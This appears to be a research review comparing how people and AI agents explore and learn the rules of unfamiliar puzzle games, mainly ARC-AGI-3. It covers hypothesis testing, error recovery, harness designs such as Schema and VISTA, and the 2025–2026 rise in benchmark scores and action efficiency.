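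At least one such rough description appeared in 72 of the 144 human games (50.0%) and 17 of the 119 agent games (14.3%). Counting by game raises the human share, because a single vague remark is enough for a game to count and the human games were longer. The agents also had good reason to be exact, because Schema and OPINE-World have the model build a program that imitates the game, which requires numbers.

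The difference may still reflect how people think. Players can often avoid an enemy with only a rough idea of its behaviour, and few people would count pixels to refine that idea. A better test would be to ask people and agents the same question, such as where an enemy will be in five moves, and check whether those who described its behaviour only roughly could answer.

People and agents drew analogies to things outside the game about equally often, people in 25.7% of their games and agents in 21.8%. One person mistook an object for a teleport pipe from Mario, and an agent compared LF52 to peg solitaire.

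### Errors and recovery

Liu and colleagues separated mistaken beliefs from plans that failed and from slips, where the player pressed or clicked something they hadn't intended:

| Event | People, 144 games | Later corrected | Agents, 119 games | Later corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong conclusion about a rule | 15 | 11 | 593 | 451 |
| Failed attempt at a goal | 1,002 | 916 | 822 | 728 |
| Slip | 136 | 134 | 7 | 6 |

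People and agents both had about seven failed attempts per game and recovered from around 90% of them. In LP85, for example, a participant put an orange object in place, found that moving a yellow one shifted the orange one again, and worked out a new order.

People reached about one wrong conclusion in every ten games, while agents reached about five in every game. The human figure seems too low for people learning unfamiliar games. Dunbar and Klahr's students proposed an average of 4.6 explanations for a single key, and only one could be right. Liu and colleagues don't count tentative guesses as errors, and they acknowledge that agents' notes and code make beliefs easier to check. People said 79 times that they didn't understand a rule, without offering an explanation, and agents did so 29 times. In some cases where an agent would record a wrong belief, a person may simply be confused.

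The recovery rates are high partly because the comparison includes only successful games, in which the player must have overcome any error that would have prevented success. Including failed games would probably lower the rates and might also change how much exploration appears to happen without a hypothesis.

### Spoken thoughts and written reasoning

Besides putting detail ahead of speed, the instructions told participants that they needed to experiment, which probably encouraged them to look for explanations.

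Research suggests that how people are asked to think aloud can affect their performance. *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (2011) combines 94 studies that compared people who talked during a task with people who worked silently. Simply voicing thoughts had almost no effect on performance, while describing or explaining them improved it. Both tended to slow people down. Wurgaft and colleagues also found that talking slowed people slightly, from 117.7 to 125.1 seconds per puzzle, without changing which puzzles they found hard. Liu and colleagues asked people to say everything on their minds but also to give detailed explanations, so their request falls somewhere between voicing thoughts and explaining them.

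An agent's written reasoning may not determine what it does. When Jia and Mu planted an error in the reasoning of Gemma-2-9B, a small model from 2024, and made it continue from there, it reached a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths problems and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The written steps therefore seem to matter more when a problem is difficult for the model. ARC-AGI-3 is hard enough that an agent's stated hypothesis probably often guides its actions, but this result from a much weaker model can't show how often.

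GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models in the agent data, so it also labelled its own runs. Its own style of reasoning may be easier for it to interpret than a person's half-finished sentences. Having a different model repeat the labelling would be a simple check.

### Do people test hypotheses while models do not?

The results are strong evidence against the claim that only people, not models, test hypotheses. Combining the two sets of percentages shows that hypothesis testing accounts for about 18% of human actions and 21% of successful agents' actions, without counting any of the agents' combined category. The labels would have to be badly wrong for agents to have done almost no hypothesis testing.

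Samiei and colleagues provide evidence from players' actions rather than their self-reports. When a machine needed two objects at once, average adults gradually moved from testing single objects to testing pairs. GPT-5 also adjusted the number of objects it tested at once as it narrowed down the explanations, but the best human players settled on useful combinations faster.

Warrier and colleagues write that models, like people, form and test hypotheses. But a model can do this regularly and still choose poor tests or draw the wrong conclusions from them.

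Some models did have trouble drawing conclusions. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes models that abandoned correct hypotheses or held on to wrong ones. They often knew which action had caused a change but did not infer a general rule from it, and sometimes they mistook the game for another one. They could also beat a level without learning why their actions had worked.

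Memory seems to be part of the problem. In Liu and colleagues' data, GPT-6 Astra recognised 221 rules with the Standard harness and later lost or changed its understanding of 55 of them. With the Provider Adapter, which keeps more of the model's earlier reasoning, this happened with only 4 of 132 rules. The two setups also reveal different amounts of that reasoning, so the real difference may be smaller.

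The harnesses may also account for some of the hypothesis testing. OPINE-World builds it into the procedure, and VISTA advises the model to keep revising its account of the game. Separate figures for the 100 direct runs would show how often models test hypotheses without this help.

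## How far have agents closed the gap, and by what kind of exploration?

In the summer of 2025, the leading ARC-AGI-3 agents tried hundreds of thousands of actions until something worked, and hardly tested hypotheses. Just over a year later, a language model could finish nearly every game, typically in about half as many actions as people needed.

### Blind search in the 2025 preview

Before it launched the full benchmark, ARC Prize ran a 30-day competition with three public games and three private ones. These are five of the agents it tested on the private games:

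| Agent | Method | Levels completed | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Learns which actions change the screen | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | Maps the screens it has seen and learns which moves lead to progress | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Maps the screens it has seen | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| Fluxonian | Language model that writes code | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |
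| Play Zero Agent | Random play plus a language model that watches video | 5 | 7,226 | 4.37% |

StochasticGoose, the winner, used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen. In the public game vc33, it clicked almost 350 times with no result before it learned which objects respond. It then clicked mostly on those objects, but had no representation of what they were for.

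StochasticGoose used about 14,200 actions for every level it completed. The human reference is about 94 actions per level in the 25 games that later became the public set. This ratio of about 150 to 1 is rough, because the games are different and the agent's total includes actions on levels it never finished, but StochasticGoose clearly learned much less from each action than people do.

Explore It Till You Solve It, the agent described in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025), was more systematic. It divides the screen into single-colour regions, ignores what looks like a status bar, and treats each distinct picture as a state. It records where every action leads, building a graph of states and the moves between them. In each state it tries an untested action, starting with regions that look like buttons. When none are left,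 it takes the shortest known route to a state that still has one. It tries less promising regions only when it has run out of promising ones in every state it can reach.

This agent does not represent goals or infer rules, but with 4,000 actions per game it completed 10 levels of the private games, compared with 6 for random play and 5 for the GPT-4.1 language model agent. In full eight-hour runs, it completed a median of 30 of the 52 levels across all six games. It got stuck where there were too many states to visit, such as from the third level of ls20 onwards.

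In the official run, it completed only 12 private levels instead of its usual 16 because of a bug in how it handled resets. It didn't mark actions that caused a reset as tested, so it kept repeating the same action and resetting the game, which would leave many resets and almost no experiments in the log.

Blind search stopped working well once ARC Prize scored efficiency more strictly. In an interview with Tim Scarfe, StochasticGoose's developer explains why the agent's approach failed under the new rules. An agent that takes 14,200 actions on a level with a baseline of 94 would score about 0.004% on that level under RHAE, and an official run would have ended long before the agent took that many actions.

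### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The Decoder reported that every frontier model scored below 1% when the full benchmark launched in March 2026. The table shows how scores on the unpublished games have risen since then. It has a separate column for runs with the Provider Adapter, which uses the memory features that each model's maker provides. The two July scores come from the official setup at the time.

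| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard or earlier official setup | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.5% | |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

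The dates and most of the higher scores come from ARC Prize's *Results* page, which lists one score per model without naming the setup. Fable 5.2's 97.7% is presumably a Provider Adapter score, since it is far above the model's Standard score. The last three Standard scores come from the news site Paktechstan, which reported the results ARC Prize released on 4 December.

The public games are easier, so their scores should be compared separately. In the official setup, Opus 5 scored 40.7% on the public games and 30.2% on the unpublished ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% and 7.8%. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Opus 5 also beat five public games that no model had beaten before.

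Memory accounts for a large part of the remaining gap on the Standard harness. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, and it scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the Standard harness and between 96.7% and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The model can therefore explore well enough to find the rules of nearly every game when it keeps its earlier reasoning. OpenAI gives a similar example from July. No frontier model on the leaderboard had passed the first level of the public game cd82, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and summarise long histories.

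Many models remain far behind, so GPT-6.2 Astra's score doesn't show that current AI models in general explore these games as well as people. Grok 4.7 scored 10.1% in September, and in October DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8% and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8%.

Agents that run offline on limited hardware have also improved a great deal. Tufa Labs, the company behind StochasticGoose, won the first stage of ARC Prize's 2026 competition in June with The Duck, an agent in which a fairly small language model writes and runs Python code between moves. ARC Prize reports that hand-made tools made The Duck worse. The third-place agent also got its best score with its extra components switched off. The runner-up kept a little of StochasticGoose's approach by no longer clicking on types of object that never changed anything.

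In December, Tufa Labs won the overall competition with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. The agent tests ideas about the rules with short batches of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts. It has no separate component trained to explore. Over 16 months, the leading competition agents had gone from searching for anything that moves to testing explicit guesses.

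### Schema's programs

In Schema, a language model writes its account of a game as a program that predicts the next screen from the current one and a chosen action. Zeng and colleagues describe four operations:

1. The model writes or revises the program.
2. The harness runs all past actions through the program and reports every wrong prediction.
3. The model searches inside the program for a sequence of moves that leads to a target. The target can be the goal of the level or a situation that would test an uncertain rule.
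4. The harness plays the sequence one move at a time and stops at the first wrong prediction.

In the invented game with the blue cell, a model's program might omit the rule that the gap closes after five steps, and so predict that the gap stays open. If the model planned a slow route, the harness would stop as soon as the gap closed, revealing the countdown while the model was trying to finish the level. Every move towards the goal therefore also tests the program, so exploration is partly a by-product of execution.

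Zeng and colleagues tested Schema on the 25 public games with three models, one of them at two levels of reasoning effort. In the official setup, these four configurations scored 1.2% to 20.2%. In ordinary coding harnesses, where the models could take notes and run code, they scored 45.4% to 62.3%. With Schema, they scored 86.1% to 99.2%.

To find out which parts of Schema matter, the researchers removed them one at a time. They used Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games with the longest human baselines:

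| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Without checks against past play | 62.3% |
| Without search inside the program | 59.2% |
| With a prose description instead of a program | 58.8% |
| Without stopping at wrong predictions | 52.4% |

With only ten games, the order of the middle three versions could easily change. The largest loss came from letting a plan continue after one of its predictions failed. In that version, 58% of all actions came after a failed prediction in the same plan. In the second level of LS20, for example, the model assumed that refuelling stations could be reused. It made 42 more moves after the first wrong prediction, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy.

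Schema also reduced failed guesses in DiG-bench, where an agent can lose a life for a wrong answer. With GPT-6 Astra at medium effort, Schema won 19 of the 21 public games and lost 34 lives, while the basic harness won 11 and lost 96. Losing fewer lives is better evidence of good exploration than a low action count, because it suggests that the agent found out more before answering.

### VISTA's stored screens

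VISTA gets similar results on ARC-AGI-3 without building a program of the game. It stores every screen the game shows, including the short animations after each move, and lets the model retrieve old screens or enlarge part of one. The model keeps notes and predicts what a move will do before making it. Han and colleagues report that VISTA with Claude Opus 5 finished all 25 public games and scored 100%.

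If the model misses what happened when a block moved, it can replay the animation without using any actions, while a person might have to reset and repeat the opening.

At least one program-writing agent, Tycho, also scored 100% on the public games, so you can't tell from a high score which method an agent used. Han and colleagues expect programs to be harder to write for more visually complex worlds. This is plausible, but it can't be tested on games made of flat coloured cells.

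### Which parts of a coding agent matter?

In July 2026, Rodionov compared four versions of one coding agent on the public games. All four could run Python and keep files, but they had different instructions:

| Version | What the agent had to do |
|---|---|
| Textual | Describe the game's rules in words |
| Executable | Also write a program that imitates the game |
| Simplification | Also replace special cases in the program with general rules, when prompted |
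| Verification | Also make the program reproduce all past screens exactly, using supplied checking tools |

Rodionov ran each version once per game with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, at two levels of reasoning effort. The verification version scored highest in all four conditions, sometimes narrowly, but used considerably more resources. Requiring a program didn't reliably help on its own, since the textual version beat the executable one in both GPT-5.5 conditions. Using a better model or more reasoning often made a bigger difference than changing the version.

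With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the textual version completed every public level with 41% fewer actions than people. The verification version scored higher and also succeeded with less reasoning effort. So the strongest model no longer needed Rodionov's three requirements to finish the games, though it could still write small programs.

This seems to conflict with Schema, which lost 14 points when prose replaced the program. But Zeng and colleagues used an older model on the ten longest games, where there was more room to fail. Their program also had a larger role, because the harness searched inside it and checked each move against its predictions. Both experiments support checking an account of the game against the evidence. The results differ mainly on whether that account has to be a program, which probably depends on how good the model is without one.

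All of these results, including the perfect scores, come from the public games. GPT-5.6 Sol came out after those games, so Rodionov treats its results only as evidence that agents have mastered the public set. GPT-6 Astra's scores on unpublished games make it unlikely that memorised solutions explain progress as a whole, but they don't show that Schema, VISTA or Rodionov's agent would do equally well on new games.

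### Fewer actions than people

Several agents now use far fewer actions than the human reference:

| Agent | Games | Actions compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| VISTA with Claude Opus 5 | Public | 57% fewer in total |
| Rodionov's verification version with GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Over 50% fewer in total |
| Schema with Claude Fable 5 | Public | 43% fewer in total |
| Rodionov's textual version with GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 41% fewer in total |
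| GPT-6 Astra with the Provider Adapter | Not specified | 52% fewer per level on average |

VISTA used 7,302 actions across the 25 games, compared with 17,135 for people. Long games dominate these totals, while Astra's average counts each level equally. Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels, so its lead doesn't come from just a few very efficient games.

This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected that even an agent able to finish a game would need many more actions than a person to work it out. Instead, frontier models tend either to misunderstand a game and fail or to understand it and play about as efficiently as people. Astra's notes show how precisely it tracks a game it has understood. It invented a compact notation for objects, positions and planned moves, and one note recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates and facing direction, and the fact that the player was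 carrying nothing.

A low action count doesn't show that an agent explored efficiently, because the count also depends on how well the agent plans. In the fifth level of LS20, the version of Schema without search started with a program that correctly predicted all 252 recorded steps. It then took 233 actions to finish, 3.6 times as many as the 65 the complete version took. The agent already had a good model of the rules, so most of the difference probably came from planning rather than from discovering rules.

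An agent may also need little exploration because it has seen similar games in training. The Decoder describes tests of Opus 5 on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on games of this kind, though the Witness results can't show what Anthropic trained it on. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results don't rule out broader gains in reasoning.

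An agent that recognises a familiar rule isn't cheating, since people also bring experience from other games. But a player who guesses the rules immediately has explored very little, so an efficient result then reflects prior knowledge more than exploration. Private games prevent an agent from memorising solutions, but it may still have practised similar games. This is a reason to test agents on rules that resemble existing games as little as possible.

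### AutumnBench's ageing scores

AutumnBench still shows a wide gap. People score 90.2%, Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026) scores 39.9%, and o3 (April 2025) scores 27.5%. But Opus 4.6 appears to be the most recent model with a published score, and it predates all the rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3.

It's hard to predict how a current model would do on AutumnBench. Finishing ARC-AGI-3 levels doesn't guarantee a high score there, because AutumnBench has hidden timing, randomness and prediction tests. But the best official score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 30.2% between March and July, before the Provider Adapter existed, so a score from February is weak evidence of what models can do in December.

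In the Schema paper, Zeng and colleagues cite AutumnBench and DiG-bench for the claim that even the strongest models fall short of people in unfamiliar environments, but the paper's own results make that general claim look out of date. The best model in the DiG-bench paper had a win rate of 71.4%. In Schema's tests, GPT-6 Astra won 19 of DiG-bench's 21 public games with only the basic harness, though those games may be easier than the full set of 70.

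### What the baseline measures once agents match it

A human baseline is most useful when scores are spread out below it. On ARC-AGI-3, it still separates a model at 6% from one at 60%. It also still separates the leading models from each other when they use the Standard harness, but with the Provider Adapter it now shows little more than that a model has reached human level.

Near 100%, RHAE rises little with further improvement. Astra scored 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort. Over the 55 unpublished games, that difference is worth less than one complete game, so a single hard level could decide which run scores higher. Schema used about a third more actions than VISTA but scored less than one point lower (99.2% against 100%).

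Raw action counts would keep the comparison informative for longer, especially alongside the counts for the median and fastest first-time players on each level. Eventually the human reference would stop mattering for efficiency, and a better standard would be the length of the shortest possible solution plus the fewest actions needed to discover the rules. The shortest solution is easy to calculate for many games, but the number of actions needed to discover the rules depends on what a player already believes. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

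Findings about behaviour also go out of date. The AutumnBench results on resets, no-ops and repeated openings describe five models from 2025. The best model in both the nexiom experiment and the hidden-curve tests was GPT-5, also from 2025. A model's behaviour can change with its training, its memory or a sentence in its prompt, so the finding that models rarely reset may no longer hold for the models people use now.

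Some weaknesses have lasted longer. In Learn2Play Bench, agents using Opus 5, released in July 2026, still gave up on promising combinations after one bad result. Running GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 on AutumnBench's 129 problems, and recording every reset and no-op, would show which of the habits seen in 2025 remain. The comparison wouldn't require new human players if the researchers still have the original logs.
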